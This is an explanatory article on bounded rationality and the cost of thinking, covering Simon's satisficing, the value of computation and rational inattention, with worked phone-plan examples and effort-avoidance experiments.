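# Bounded rationality: weighing the cost of thinking against the quality of everyday decisions

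## What a good decision is when thinking has a cost

Bounded rationality is good reasoning and choice by someone with limited time, information and computing power. The idea comes from economics and psychology, and it matters for judging when a person has made a mistake. Suppose someone is choosing between two phone plans. One costs €20 a month with unlimited data, and the other costs €14 plus a charge for every gigabyte above five. To find out which is cheaper, the person would have to look up each month's data use in a year of bills and do the sums. That might take an hour, and it would probably show that one plan saves a euro or two a month. Many people glance at the two offers and take the flat rate, and some of them end up on the more expensive plan. Whether they chose badly depends on whether we count the hour they would have spent comparing the plans.

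### Expected utility and the free calculation

The standard theory of rational choice does not count the time spent deciding. A person who follows expected utility theory lists the outcomes each option might have, gives each outcome a probability and a utility (a number for how much the person values it), multiplies the two and adds up the products. The rational choice is the option with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet with even chances of losing €10 and winning €20. If utility is simply money, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. With a two-thirds chance of losing, it is worth €0. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit this rule if they meet certain conditions. The person must be able to rank any two options, never rank options in a circle, find no option infinitely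 better than another, and keep the same order between two options when each is mixed with the same third one. Utilities can then be assigned so that the person always prefers the option with the higher sum. The proof covers only the pattern of the preferences, not how the person arrives at them or how long that takes.

This hardly matters for the €5 bet. It matters more as the calculations get longer, because the theory assumes that people already know everything that follows from what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Under this assumption, someone who has seen the phone bills counts as knowing which plan is cheaper, since the rest is arithmetic.

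Leonard Savage, a statistician and one of the founders of modern decision theory, gave an example of this difficulty in 1967. Suppose someone has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a bettor who complied fully with the theory would have to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage thought this wasteful. He wondered whether the theory could be improved by including the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox, as he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

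An example suggests where a paradox might come from. Suppose a bettor wins €10 for correctly naming the billionth digit. A sensible bettor treats the ten digits as equally likely, so a guess is worth €1. A computed answer is worth €10, so computing is worthwhile if it costs less than €9. But the theory doesn't allow the bettor to treat the digits as equally likely. Logic fixes the digit, so the only consistent probabilities are one for the true digit and zero for the other nine, and a bettor who held those would gain nothing by computing. The estimated value of thinking therefore depends on an uncertainty that a perfectly rational person could not have.

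There are several replies to Savage's worry. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1983 that the bettor imagine an accomplice who knows the digit of pi but has revealed too little about it. The bettor can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without being inconsistent, though as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this changes the subject of the uncertainty. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept omniscience as the ideal and developed an index of how far a person's probabilities fall short of it. Bruno de Finetti proposed admitting only states of affairs that someone could verify by a finite procedure. This seems to do little for the bettor, since a finite procedure can verify a digit of pi and the only difficulty is the work it takes. None of these replies fully removes the worry. In practice people manage without a solution by treating the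 result of a calculation they have not done as one more thing they are unsure of, like tomorrow's weather. This is all we need to account for the effort of thinking.

### Simon's proposal

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, came to the problem through a field study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–5, which he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together and constantly quarrelled over how much to spend on upkeep and how much on supervising the children. According to his economics books, they should have shifted money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. The two managers could not do this because nobody had a way to measure the return on upkeep or supervision. One manager thought of a playground as a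 green space in a grey city, the other as a place where children played with adult guidance, and there was no common scale on which to compare the two.

Twenty years later, Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out what the classical theory requires of a chooser: a definite value for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those values, and either certainty about what each option leads to or a probability for each result. He found no evidence that people do, or could, perform these computations when a choice is at all complex. In chess, for example, sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon looked only for lines that led to clearly won positions, and had to examine fewer than a hundred continuations in each of the two positions he tried. He acknowledged that his evidence about ordinary choices was casual.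 The paper does not use the phrase "bounded rationality". McSweeney's *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* dates its first appearance to 1957, four years after Simon had put forward the ideas in a study for the RAND Corporation.

Simon proposed replacing the classical theory with satisficing, taking the first option that meets a set standard, called the aspiration level, instead of searching for the best. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come in one at a time, and he takes the first that is at least that high. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 would both pass, yet any rational seller would rather have $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, because he has to accept or refuse the first before he sees the next.

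The difficulty is then choosing the standard, and Simon worked out what the best one would be. Each day, the seller should accept an offer only if it beats what he can expect to get by refusing it and setting his price as well as possible on every later day. Suppose that each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and that he must sell by Friday. On Friday he takes whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average, so on Thursday he should refuse anything below $15,000. Going into Thursday, then, he can expect the average of $15,000, $15,000 and $20,000, about $16,700, so on Wednesday he should hold out for $20,000. This is easy to work out once he has the probabilities, but a real seller would need to know the distribution of offers for every remaining day, and hardly anyone does. Simon's seller instead starts with a high price, watches what people offer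 and moves the price up or down until someone meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

Aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A persistent searcher may widen the search before lowering their aspiration level. In his 1956 sequel, Simon argued that many environments are structured so that a creature can manage with even simpler ways of choosing.

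In 1961 the economist George Stigler treated search as an optimization problem that includes the cost of searching. In his example, someone buying a second-hand car keeps looking until the cost of one more look equals its expected return. Simon conceded that in the long run an aspiration level that keeps adapting might lead to the same choices as Stigler's rule, but he disagreed about how people reach those choices. Unlike the satisficer, Stigler's buyer has to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation that was already too complicated to calculate. Simon's argument seems right, but it leaves open how good the aspiration level is. Someone who satisfices with a badly chosen one, and has no chance to correct it, will do badly, however little effort it takes.

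### Three things people mean by "bounded rationality"

Simon's early papers explained what he opposed more clearly than what he proposed, and later writers interpreted bounded rationality in different ways. The psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, distinguish three uses of the term. Two people arguing over whether a habit is rational may well be using different ones.

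Many economists define a good decision as one that is optimal once the costs of search and thought are included. A person who wants a used car stops looking once further search would cost more, in money and lost opportunities, than it would bring in. On this view people still maximize, and the theorist only has to list their constraints. Todd and Gigerenzer object that the buyer would have to predict what further search would find, what it would cost and how else the time could be used, which can be harder than choosing a car in the first place.

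The objection applies to a buyer who actually does this sum. It has less force against the economist Milton Friedman's version, in which people only behave *as if* they had done it, or if one optimizes the procedure and the single choice follows from it. Researchers in artificial intelligence developed this last idea under the name bounded optimality. A short essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, illustrates it with a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull the pedestrian clear is not much use if it takes more than a few seconds. A bystander can have a good way of reacting without comparing alternatives on the spot, because it may already have been selected through training, habit or evolution.

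Todd and Gigerenzer themselves mean a fit between the mind and its environment, which they call ecological rationality. They borrow Simon's image of a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the capacities of the mind and the other is the structure of the task. For example, a person who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. This is a heuristic, a decision procedure that ignores some information or skips some inferences, and it works where people are more likely to have heard of big cities. The person does not weigh the time and effort of thinking against its benefits. Todd and Gigerenzer also hold that using less information sometimes gives more accurate answers. In those cases, a heuristic would be worth using even if thinking took no time or effort.

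Some psychologists and behavioural economists treat bounded rationality mainly as a catalogue of systematic errors, such as overconfidence, neglect of base rates and the sunk-cost fallacy. They study these errors to learn about the mind's limits. Todd and Gigerenzer object that this approach takes for granted, as its standard of correctness, the optimizing theories that Simon rejected. They point to experiments in which overconfidence disappeared when the researchers drew their questions at random from an environment instead of selecting them.

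All three descriptions can be true of the person with the phone plan. The person did overpay, an hour of sums would have cost more than the overpayment, and taking the flat rate may be a good rule in a market where flat rates are usually cheap. Confusion starts when someone infers one description from another, especially "this mistake was sensible" from "people have limited minds". Limited minds explain why people make mistakes, but to call a particular mistake sensible, a person has to show that avoiding it would have cost more than making it.

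### Judging a choice and judging a way of choosing

Simon later distinguished substantive from procedural rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the person's goals, given the conditions and constraints. It is procedurally rational if the person reached it in a sensible way. Behaviour can be rational in one sense but not the other, so the two need separate names once we count the time and effort of thinking.

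A choice is *locally suboptimal* if another available option was better, considering that choice alone and ignoring the cost of thinking. A choice is *globally rational* if it comes from the procedure that does best across all the choices it governs, counting the cost of thinking and any later costs. The same choice can be both locally suboptimal and globally rational. Simon used "global rationality" for nearly the opposite, the classical ideal of a chooser who can compute everything.

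Suppose a person makes a hundred purchases a year, choosing between two offers each time. In ninety of them the better offer saves €5, and in the other ten it saves €50. If the person only glances at the offers, they pick the worse one one time in five, but the glance takes almost no time. If they compare the offers fully, they always find the better one, but the comparison takes €6 worth of time. They could also spend 20 cents' worth of attention on each purchase judging how much is at stake, then compare fully if it seems to be a lot and glance otherwise.

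| Procedure | Lost through worse choices | Cost of thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance every time | €190 | €0 | €190 |
| Compare fully every time | €0 | €600 | €600 |
| Glance, but compare fully when a lot is at stake | €90 | €80 | €170 |

The mixed procedure comes out best, even though it picks the worse offer in eighteen of the small purchases. Each of those choices is locally suboptimal by €5 but globally rational, at least among these three procedures. Amos Tversky made a similar point in 1969 about people with circular preferences. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that the method that produces such preferences may turn out to be superior once one allows for the difficulty of evaluating the options.

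The person who glances at everything has a weaker case. Comparing everything would cost that person three times as much, but glancing is still €20 worse than the mixed procedure, which was also available. To justify a habit, one has to compare it with the other procedures the person could have used, not just point out that thinking is expensive. The result also depends on small quantities. If sorting took 50 cents' worth of attention per purchase instead of 20, the mixed procedure would cost €200 in all, and glancing every time would cost less.

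The table leaves out what happens afterwards. Say the ten large purchases are contracts, and a person who only glances at them overlooks exit fees that come to €40 a year. Glancing every time then costs €230, and the mixed procedure wins even with the dearer sorting. With this third item included, the measure of a decision procedure is

**net benefit = expected quality of the choice − cost of thinking − later costs**

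with all three terms in the same unit and averaged over the choices that the procedure governs. The table gives quality as money lost against the better offer, which puts the procedures in the same order. Each consequence belongs in one term only, so an exit fee that someone has already subtracted from the quality of the choice must not appear again as a later cost.

Simon anticipated both subtractions. He noted that if we could measure the pay-off and the cost of finding options on the same scale, we could combine them to define an optimal degree of persistence in searching. He also suggested splitting the pay-off of each choice into its immediate benefit and the position it leaves the chooser in for later choices. Later costs can be negative, since a choice may leave someone better placed than before. One of Simon's examples is a creature that learns how well it likes cheese only by eating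 some.

But he doubted that people in general know these costs, which limits how anyone can use the formula. It is a standard for comparing procedures. Working it out before every purchase would only add to the thinking it is meant to reduce, because deciding how to decide also takes thought. Used as a standard, it gives a short routine. A person estimates how much a further piece of thought would improve the choice and what that thought would cost, and stops when the cost is higher than the improvement. They then add up the results of following this procedure over all the choices it will govern, including later costs, and compare the total with that of the other procedures they could actually follow.

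## Estimating what more thought is worth

The first step in that routine is to estimate how much a further piece of thought would improve the choice, which it can do only by changing the choice. Someone who will choose plan A regardless of what a calculation shows has no practical reason to do the calculation. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, a philosophy dissertation on inference, borrows an example from the logician Johan van Benthem. A waiter brings three dishes to a table of three, finds out who ordered the first two, and infers that the remaining dish belongs to the remaining diner. Many other conclusions follow from the same information, but this is the one that settles where to put the plate.

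A rough formula for the value of thinking comes from jimrandomh (2009), in *How Much Thought*, a post on the web forum LessWrong:

**value of thinking = cost of being wrong × (chance of moving from wrong to right − chance of moving from right to wrong)**

Suppose the wrong phone plan costs $100 more than the right one over the life of a contract. If an hour spent studying the bills has a 30% chance of switching a person from the wrong plan to the right one and a 10% chance of doing the reverse, the hour is worth $100 × (0.3 − 0.1) = $20, before subtracting the value of the time spent. A person who is already 95% sure of having the right plan can expect to gain at most $5, because there is only a 5% chance of a mistake to correct.

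The formula assumes all mistakes are equally expensive. But the wrong plan might cost an extra $1 a month or an extra $80, and thinking is more likely to catch large mistakes than small ones. A better definition has to average over mistakes of every size.

### The value of a computation

On a person's present information, one option looks best. Call its expected utility U₀. After some more thought the person will have new estimates and will take whichever option then looks best, with expected utility U₁. They can't know U₁ beforehand, since it depends on what the thinking turns up, but they can average it over the possible results:

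**value of thinking = average of U₁ over the possible results − U₀**

Subtracting the cost of thinking from its value gives the net value. As long as the person's probabilities are sound, the value before costs can't be negative, because they could always ignore the result. That value is zero if the same option would look best whatever the result.

This definition grew out of work on buying information. In 1966 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, showed how to value evidence by how much it improves the decision it informs. In 1968 Matheson extended this method to calculations, and I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea to control a chess program's search, as Hay, Russell and colleagues recount in *Selecting Computations* (2014). Good had already, in 1952, distinguished reasoning that obeys decision theory regardless of the effort (Type I rationality) from reasoning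 that takes that effort into account (Type II).

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies the definition to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer program has to recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, she may have a cardiac arrest. If she is not in respiratory failure but is put on the ventilator, she may be hard to wean off it, and a long hospital stay would expose her to pneumonia. The utilities of these outcomes determine a threshold probability of respiratory failure, above which the program should recommend treatment. The program computes upper and lower bounds on her probability of respiratory failure and gradually narrows the gap between them. In a typical run on a test network, the gap halved about every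 36 seconds.

Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and after 72 seconds the bounds on the probability are 0.45 and 0.70. More computing would make the probability more exact but wouldn't change the recommendation, so it would have no value. In the sample cases that Horvitz and colleagues tried, the program could tell whether the probability was above or below the threshold well before it finished computing.

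In the same year, Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a game program's search as a decision, valued in the same units as the moves. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the full definition that grew out of Russell and Wefald's work, in which the value of a computation is the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing to think in the best possible way, minus the cost of all that thinking. The formula above considers only one step, which makes it much easier to use, and it is often accurate enough.

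### Two phone plans

Suppose a person is choosing between two phone plans, A and B. Based on a glance at the offers and a vague memory of past bills, they expect A to be $10 a month cheaper. Their uncertainty about the true difference follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $30, so they think there is about a two-thirds chance that A is between $40 cheaper and $20 more expensive. If they had to choose now, they would take A.

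Start with what it would be worth to know the answer for certain. Write D for the true monthly saving from A, m for its mean of 10 and σ for its standard deviation of 30. If D is positive, the person takes A anyway and gains nothing from knowing. If D is negative, they switch to B and save −D. The value of perfect knowledge is therefore the average of −D over the cases where D is below zero, counting the other cases as zero. For a normal distribution this average is

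**value = σ × φ(m/σ) − m × Φ(−m/σ)**

In the formula, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula comes from writing D as m + σz, where z is a standard normal variable, so D is negative when z is below −m/σ. Over that range, the −m part of −D contributes −m times the area, and the −σz part contributes σ times the height of the curve at the cut-off, because the integral of −zφ(z) is φ(z). Here m/σ is one third, the height is 0.3774 and the area is 0.3694, so the value is 11.32 − 3.69 = $7.63. The area is also the chance that A is the wrong plan, 37%. When A is wrong, it costs an average of $20.65 a month too much, and 37% of $20.65 is also $7.63.

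A few minutes of thought can't give anyone perfect knowledge, but a person could use them to work out what one old bill would have come to under each plan. Call this a look, and suppose that it gives the true difference between the plans plus a random error with a standard deviation of $30. Psychologists have used a similar model for real choices. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes experiments in which people choose between three snacks while a camera tracks their eyes. The model treats each moment spent looking at a snack as a noisy, normally distributed sample of how much the person would like it.

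After one look, the person's best estimate of D is halfway between the $10 they started with and the figure from the bill, because the two are equally reliable. They switch to B only if this new estimate is below zero. Before looking, they can work out how far the estimate is likely to move. Their uncertainty has a variance of 30² = 900. One look removes half of it, so the new estimate has a variance of 450 around $10, and a standard deviation of $21.21. With n looks of this quality, the fraction removed is n/(n + 1). The value of n looks comes from the same formula, with the standard deviation of the new estimate in place of σ. For one look this gives 21.21 × 0.3570 − 10 × 0.3187 = $4.39.

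| Looks | Standard deviation of the new estimate | Total value | Added by the last look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.21 | $4.39 | $4.39 |
| 2 | $24.49 | $5.58 | $1.19 |
| 3 | $25.98 | $6.12 | $0.55 |
| 4 | $26.83 | $6.44 | $0.32 |
| Perfect knowledge | $30.00 | $7.63 | |

The figures are for one month's bill, and the last column uses unrounded totals. The first look provides 57% of what perfect knowledge would, and three looks provide 80%. Returns fall this quickly because each look has less uncertainty left to remove. The first removes 450 of the 900 units of variance, the second 150 and the third 75. jimrandomh expects the same pattern in general, with the first thoughts on a topic clearing up most of the confusion and later ones helping less and less.

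The example also shows that the rough formula can undervalue a look, because it applies the same average cost to every mistake. A single look has about a 23% chance of moving the person from the wrong plan to the right one, and about a 9% chance of doing the reverse. Multiplying the difference by the average cost of a mistake, $20.65, gives only about $2.80. But the mistakes that the look corrects cost $25 a month on average, while the ones it introduces cost $14. Using a separate average for each kind of mistake brings the value back to $4.39.

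The $1.19 for the second look is also an average, calculated before the first look. If the first bill comes out $10 in favour of B, the person's estimate falls to zero and another look is worth $4.89, more than the first one was. If the bill comes out $70 in favour of A, the estimate rises to $40 and another look is worth less than a cent. It therefore makes sense to recalculate the value of another look after each one instead of fixing the number of looks in advance, though turning this into a stopping rule is a separate problem.

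### What makes more thought worthwhile

The value of thinking grows in proportion to the stakes. If every amount in the example were ten times as large, each look would be worth ten times as much. The stakes also depend on how long a mistake lasts. If the person can switch plans for free after the first bill, and that bill makes the better plan obvious, a wrong choice lasts one month and the table applies as it stands. With a 24-month contract, the first look is worth about $105 and perfect knowledge about $183. Thinking is worth more in this case because the person can't undo a mistake, even though the plans are no harder to compare. *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper Horvitz first presented in 1987, defines a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of valuable resources". By that definition, choosing a plan that one can leave at any time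 is hardly a decision. Trying such a plan may teach a person more than thinking about it.

People often think longest about options that seem equally good, but whether this is worthwhile depends on why the options seem equal. The table gives the value of perfect knowledge for one month's bill under different beliefs about A and B.

| Expected saving from A | Standard deviation | Value of perfect knowledge |
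|---|---|---|
| $0 | $30 | $11.97 |
| $10 | $30 | $7.63 |
| $30 | $30 | $2.50 |
| $0 | $2 | $0.80 |
| $10 | $5 | $0.04 |

More thought is most useful when the two plans seem nearly tied and the person knows little about either, since even a small piece of evidence could change the choice and the true difference may be large. If they know both plans well and have found them to be within a couple of dollars of each other, they have almost nothing to gain from more thought. They may still feel torn, but they can toss a coin because they will lose very little with either plan.

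Uncertainty also has to be of a kind that thinking can reduce. jimrandomh describes a man who takes ten minutes to decide what to order in a restaurant, though he knows he would be happier spending them on conversation. One dish may be much better than the rest, but he has never tasted any of them, so he can't find out which by thinking about the menu. In the terms of the phone example, each look at the menu has so much error that it hardly changes his estimate.

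With more than two options, the value of thinking about one of them depends on the others. Hay and colleagues show this with three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the value of the third is known. If the third is worth 0, the second looks best, with an average of 1. Finding out its exact value wouldn't change the choice, because even 0.25 is more than the other two are worth on average. Finding out the value of the first is worth 0.25, because there is an even chance that it is 1.5, a gain of 0.5. If the third option is worth 1 instead, checking the second is worth 0.375, because the person can keep it if it is worth 1.75 and fall back on the third if it isn't. Checking the first is still worth only 0.25.

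The eye-tracking experiments are consistent with this. People look longer at the snacks they like more, and Ho and Griffiths's explanation is that those snacks matter most to the final decision. A snack the person clearly won't choose isn't worth looking at again, even if they are unsure exactly how bad it would be.

### When one more step is not enough

So far, we have valued each look as if the person had to choose right after it. Russell and Wefald called this the single-step assumption and showed that it does not hold in general. It fails when no single step would change the choice but several together might. Even so, their program for the board game Othello relied on it and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

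Another example from Hay and colleagues illustrates this. A person must choose between two treatments. One works half the time, and the other works either one time in three or two times in three, with both possibilities equally likely. Each piece of thought simulates one trial of the uncertain treatment. If the first simulated trial succeeds, the odds become two to one that this is the better version, and its estimated chance of working rises to 5/9, or 56%. One more trial would then be worth nothing, because even a failure would only lower the estimate to 50%, the same as the other treatment, and the person would gain nothing by switching. Two more trials would be worth something, because two failures in a row would lower the estimate to 44% and make switching worthwhile. On average, the pair raises the chance of success by 1/81, slightly more than one percentage point. If simulating trials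 takes little enough effort, the person should continue, but someone who looks only one step ahead will stop after the first trial, even if the next one takes almost no effort.

The phone plans can produce the same problem. Suppose A looks $30 a month cheaper, with a standard deviation of $30, under a 24-month contract. The person has only vague evidence, such as friends' remarks about their own bills, and each remark has an error with a standard deviation of $90. By the formula above, the first remark is worth about 5 cents over the whole contract, but nine remarks together are worth about $18, or $2 each. A person who values one remark at a time will decide each time that it isn't worth a phone call, and will never collect any. Here the returns to thought start close to zero and rise before they fall, contrary to the usual pattern.

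Looking one step ahead can therefore lead a person to think too little. Hay and colleagues prove that it doesn't lead a person to think too much, because whenever more thinking is worthwhile by the one-step estimate, it is also worthwhile under the best possible policy. Callaway and colleagues note that the one-step rule is optimal if each computation improves the choice less than the one before. In their example of a case where this condition doesn't hold, an official must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado then hits would be so harmful that one reassuring simulation can't justify leaving people where they are, but two or more might.

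Working out the exact value of every possible sequence of thoughts would solve the problem in principle, but it is usually harder than the original choice. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies still use one-step or other approximate methods. An easier approach uses the value of perfect knowledge as an upper limit on what more thought is worth. If knowing the answer for certain would not be worth the time and effort of the next step of thought, the person can stop. If the estimated value of that single step already outweighs the time and effort, they should continue. When neither condition holds, it helps to estimate the value of several steps together, as with the nine remarks.

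Callaway and colleagues tested a mixture of the two limits by computer. In one task, a program predicted which of two outcomes would occur, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each of which lowered its score by a fixed amount. A rule that combined the one-step value, the value of perfect knowledge and this deduction scored on average 20.3% more than the one-step rule, and at worst about 5% less than the best possible policy. When the deduction was very small, the value of perfect knowledge mattered more to the estimate. When it was large, the one-step value was enough by itself, which makes sense because a program that can gather only one piece of evidence has no later ones to plan for.

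### First impressions and missing options

A more basic difficulty is that the person has to estimate the value of thinking from the same beliefs that the thinking is supposed to check. Suppose the person choosing between A and B is overconfident. The true standard deviation of their first impression is still $30, but they believe it is $10. They will then value perfect knowledge at 83 cents instead of $7.63. They will value the first look at less than a tenth of a cent, although it is worth $4.39, and will see no reason to take it.

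Making them look at the bill wouldn't help much either. Because they trust their first impression, they give the bill only a tenth of the weight in their new estimate, and switch only if it comes out at least $90 in favour of B. This happens less than one time in a hundred, whereas a person with a realistic view of their own uncertainty would switch about 32 times in a hundred.

Researchers dispute how common this overconfidence is. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, list overconfidence among the best-known biases, but add that later analyses have challenged whether many such findings show irrational errors. For any one person, the useful evidence is their own record. Someone whose first impressions of contracts have been wrong four times in ten shouldn't assume a 5% chance of error this time, however clear the choice feels. Someone who treats every first impression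 as worthless will make the opposite mistake, overestimating the value of thinking and spending an evening on a choice they had already got right.

The estimate also leaves out options the person hasn't thought of. In the example, $7.63 is the most a person could gain by knowing everything about A and B, but thinking could gain them more if it turned up a plan C that is $15 a month cheaper than either. jimrandomh thinks people's worst mistakes are about things they never considered. Decision theory offers little help here, because it covers how to compare options once someone has listed them. Horvitz remarked in 1987 that there were no formal theories of how to set up the problem.

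A person can still roughly estimate the value of looking for other options. They can't know what they would find, but they may know how often such searches have succeeded. If ten minutes of looking has about a one in five chance of finding a plan that saves a further $15 a month, the search is worth $3 a month. That is less than the first look at the bills is worth but well over twice the value of the second, so after one look at A and B, the person would do better to search for a plan C than to keep comparing the two.

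## Putting a price on thinking

Ten minutes spent looking for a plan C may be worth $3, but a person deciding whether to look also has to know what the time costs. The easiest price to use is a wage. At $18 an hour, ten minutes cost $3, so the search would just break even if the choice mattered for only one month. If each look at an old bill also takes ten minutes, only the first is worth taking, because it brings in $4.39 and the second brings in $1.19.

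This price assumes that the person could have sold those ten minutes for $3, or values ten minutes of free time at $3. Few salaried employees can sell ten extra minutes, and for someone stuck on a train with nothing to do, the minutes may be worth almost nothing. Using a wage also puts the same price on ten minutes of mental arithmetic as on ten minutes of leafing through a brochure, though most people would much prefer the brochure.

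### Counting the steps

The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson instead counted the elementary mental steps in a decision procedure, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. Suppose three phone plans differ in four features. To score them all, a person reads twelve figures, multiplies each by the importance of that feature, adds up the products for each plan and compares the three totals. This takes 35 steps. Picking the plan with the lowest monthly fee takes five, three to read the fees and two to compare them. A theorist can work out these counts before anyone has chosen, and they don't depend on how fast the person thinks. But the theorist still has to estimate how much effort each kind of step takes, because multiplying two numbers in one's head is harder than reading them.

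*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives a general version in which a person chooses an algorithm, and the algorithm's complexity counts against the payoff. Complexity can mean the algorithm's running time, the memory it uses or how hard it is to think of. One example resembles Savage's bet on a digit of pi. Someone can win $1,000 by correctly saying whether a number is prime, but a large number may take so much computing that it is better to pass.

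In another example, a person uses a series of signals, each costly to read, to guess which of two equally likely states is true. Suppose that a right guess pays 1, each signal is right 70% of the time, and reading one costs 0.03. Someone who has to fix the number of signals in advance does best by reading three, which makes the guess right 78% of the time. They ignore everything after the third signal, so only early evidence affects their guess. Halpern and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why first impressions count for so much. However, they assume the cost of reading a signal and do not measure it. They deliberately leave the complexity function open so that it can represent different intuitions about what makes thinking costly. Anyone who uses the framework therefore has to get the cost from somewhere else.

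### Paying for information

Many economists put the price on information. In rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims introduced in papers of 1998 and 2003, a person decides how much to find out, and about what, before choosing. The cost is proportional to the reduction in the person's uncertainty. The theory measures uncertainty by entropy: multiply the probability of each possibility by the logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, and certainty has an entropy of zero. With κ (kappa) as the price of one unit of information,

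**cost of thinking = κ × (entropy before thinking − average entropy after thinking)**

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) explain where such a cost might come from. If a person learns by asking yes-or-no questions and each question has the same cost, the total cost is proportional to the number of questions they can expect to need. In the theory, they can ask about anything and settle for an unreliable answer if a reliable one costs too much.

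Suppose one of two options is worth 10 and the other 8, and the person has no idea which is which. If they end up with the better option with probability p, their average payoff is 8 + 2p, so each unit of extra accuracy is worth 2. Its cost is κ × ln(p/(1 − p)), the slope of the cost formula, which is zero at p = 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The person should stop where the two are equal. Solving for p gives

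**p = e^(10/κ) / (e^(10/κ) + e^(8/κ))**

The person picks the better option about 73% of the time with κ = 2 and about 88% of the time with κ = 1. The table compares the stopping point for κ = 2 with the two extremes.

| | Chance of the better option | Average payoff | Cost of thinking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 50% | 9.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| The best amount | 73% | 9.46 | 0.22 | 9.24 |
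| Thinking until certain | 100% | 10.00 | 1.39 | 8.61 |

The formula for p is called the logit. Economists have long used it to describe choices that are partly random, usually by assuming that people's valuations contain noise with one particular distribution. Matějka and McKay point out that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for that distribution. In their model, the randomness comes from mistakes that are not worth the effort of preventing. They prove that the logit holds for any number of options if the options look alike beforehand.

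If the options don't look alike at the start, the choice also depends on what the person already believed. In the example with κ = 2, becoming more than 73% sure is never worth the attention it takes. Someone who starts out 80% sure that option A is better should therefore take A without examining anything. B is better one time in five, and the person then always chooses wrongly, even though they have made the best use of their attention.

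Sims's 2003 version has a fixed capacity instead of a price. Information is free up to a limit, and the person can't get any more than that. The same formula then applies to a single choice, with κ as the value of a little extra capacity. When more is at stake, a person who pays by the unit can take in more information, but a person with a fixed capacity can't.

The entropy formula depends only on probabilities, not on what the question is about. At even odds, the cost is 0.69κ both for finding out whether a coin under a cup shows heads and for finding out whether a twelve-digit number is prime, although lifting a cup is much easier than testing a large number for factors. The cost is also no higher for telling 50 dots from 51 than for telling 50 from 90. Hébert and Woodford (2021), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, proposed a cost function that takes into account which possibilities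 lie close together. Rational inattention therefore seems best suited to choices where the work is looking things up, and less suited to ones where the person already has all the facts and has to work out the answer.

### What people give up to avoid effort

None of these prices measures how much people dislike thinking hard. Psychologists had long assumed that people avoid mental effort, but Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) found no direct experimental test of this assumption when they reviewed the evidence in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*.

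The researchers designed the demand-selection task. In the first experiment, 43 people repeatedly picked a card from one of two decks. Each card showed a number, and its colour determined whether they had to say if the number was below five or if it was even. The colour changed 10% of the time in one deck and 90% of the time in the other, so the second deck made people switch between the two questions much more often. The experimenters didn't mention this difference, but people chose the deck with fewer switches 68% of the time.

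The participants weren't choosing the easier deck to finish early, because they believed the session would last an hour whatever they did. They don't seem to have been avoiding mistakes either, since the fourteen people who made more errors with the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. The twelve people who said they had never noticed a difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time. When Kool and colleagues used subtraction problems in a later experiment, people chose the ones without carrying 73% of the time.

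Other researchers have found the same tendency with varying strength. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, about 800 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more, so people don't avoid effort only because they find the task too difficult. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* (2024), people chose the easier task of judging colours over judging quantities 87% of the time. But in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* (2024), people were largely indifferent between two similar levels of demand, and some preferred the harder one.

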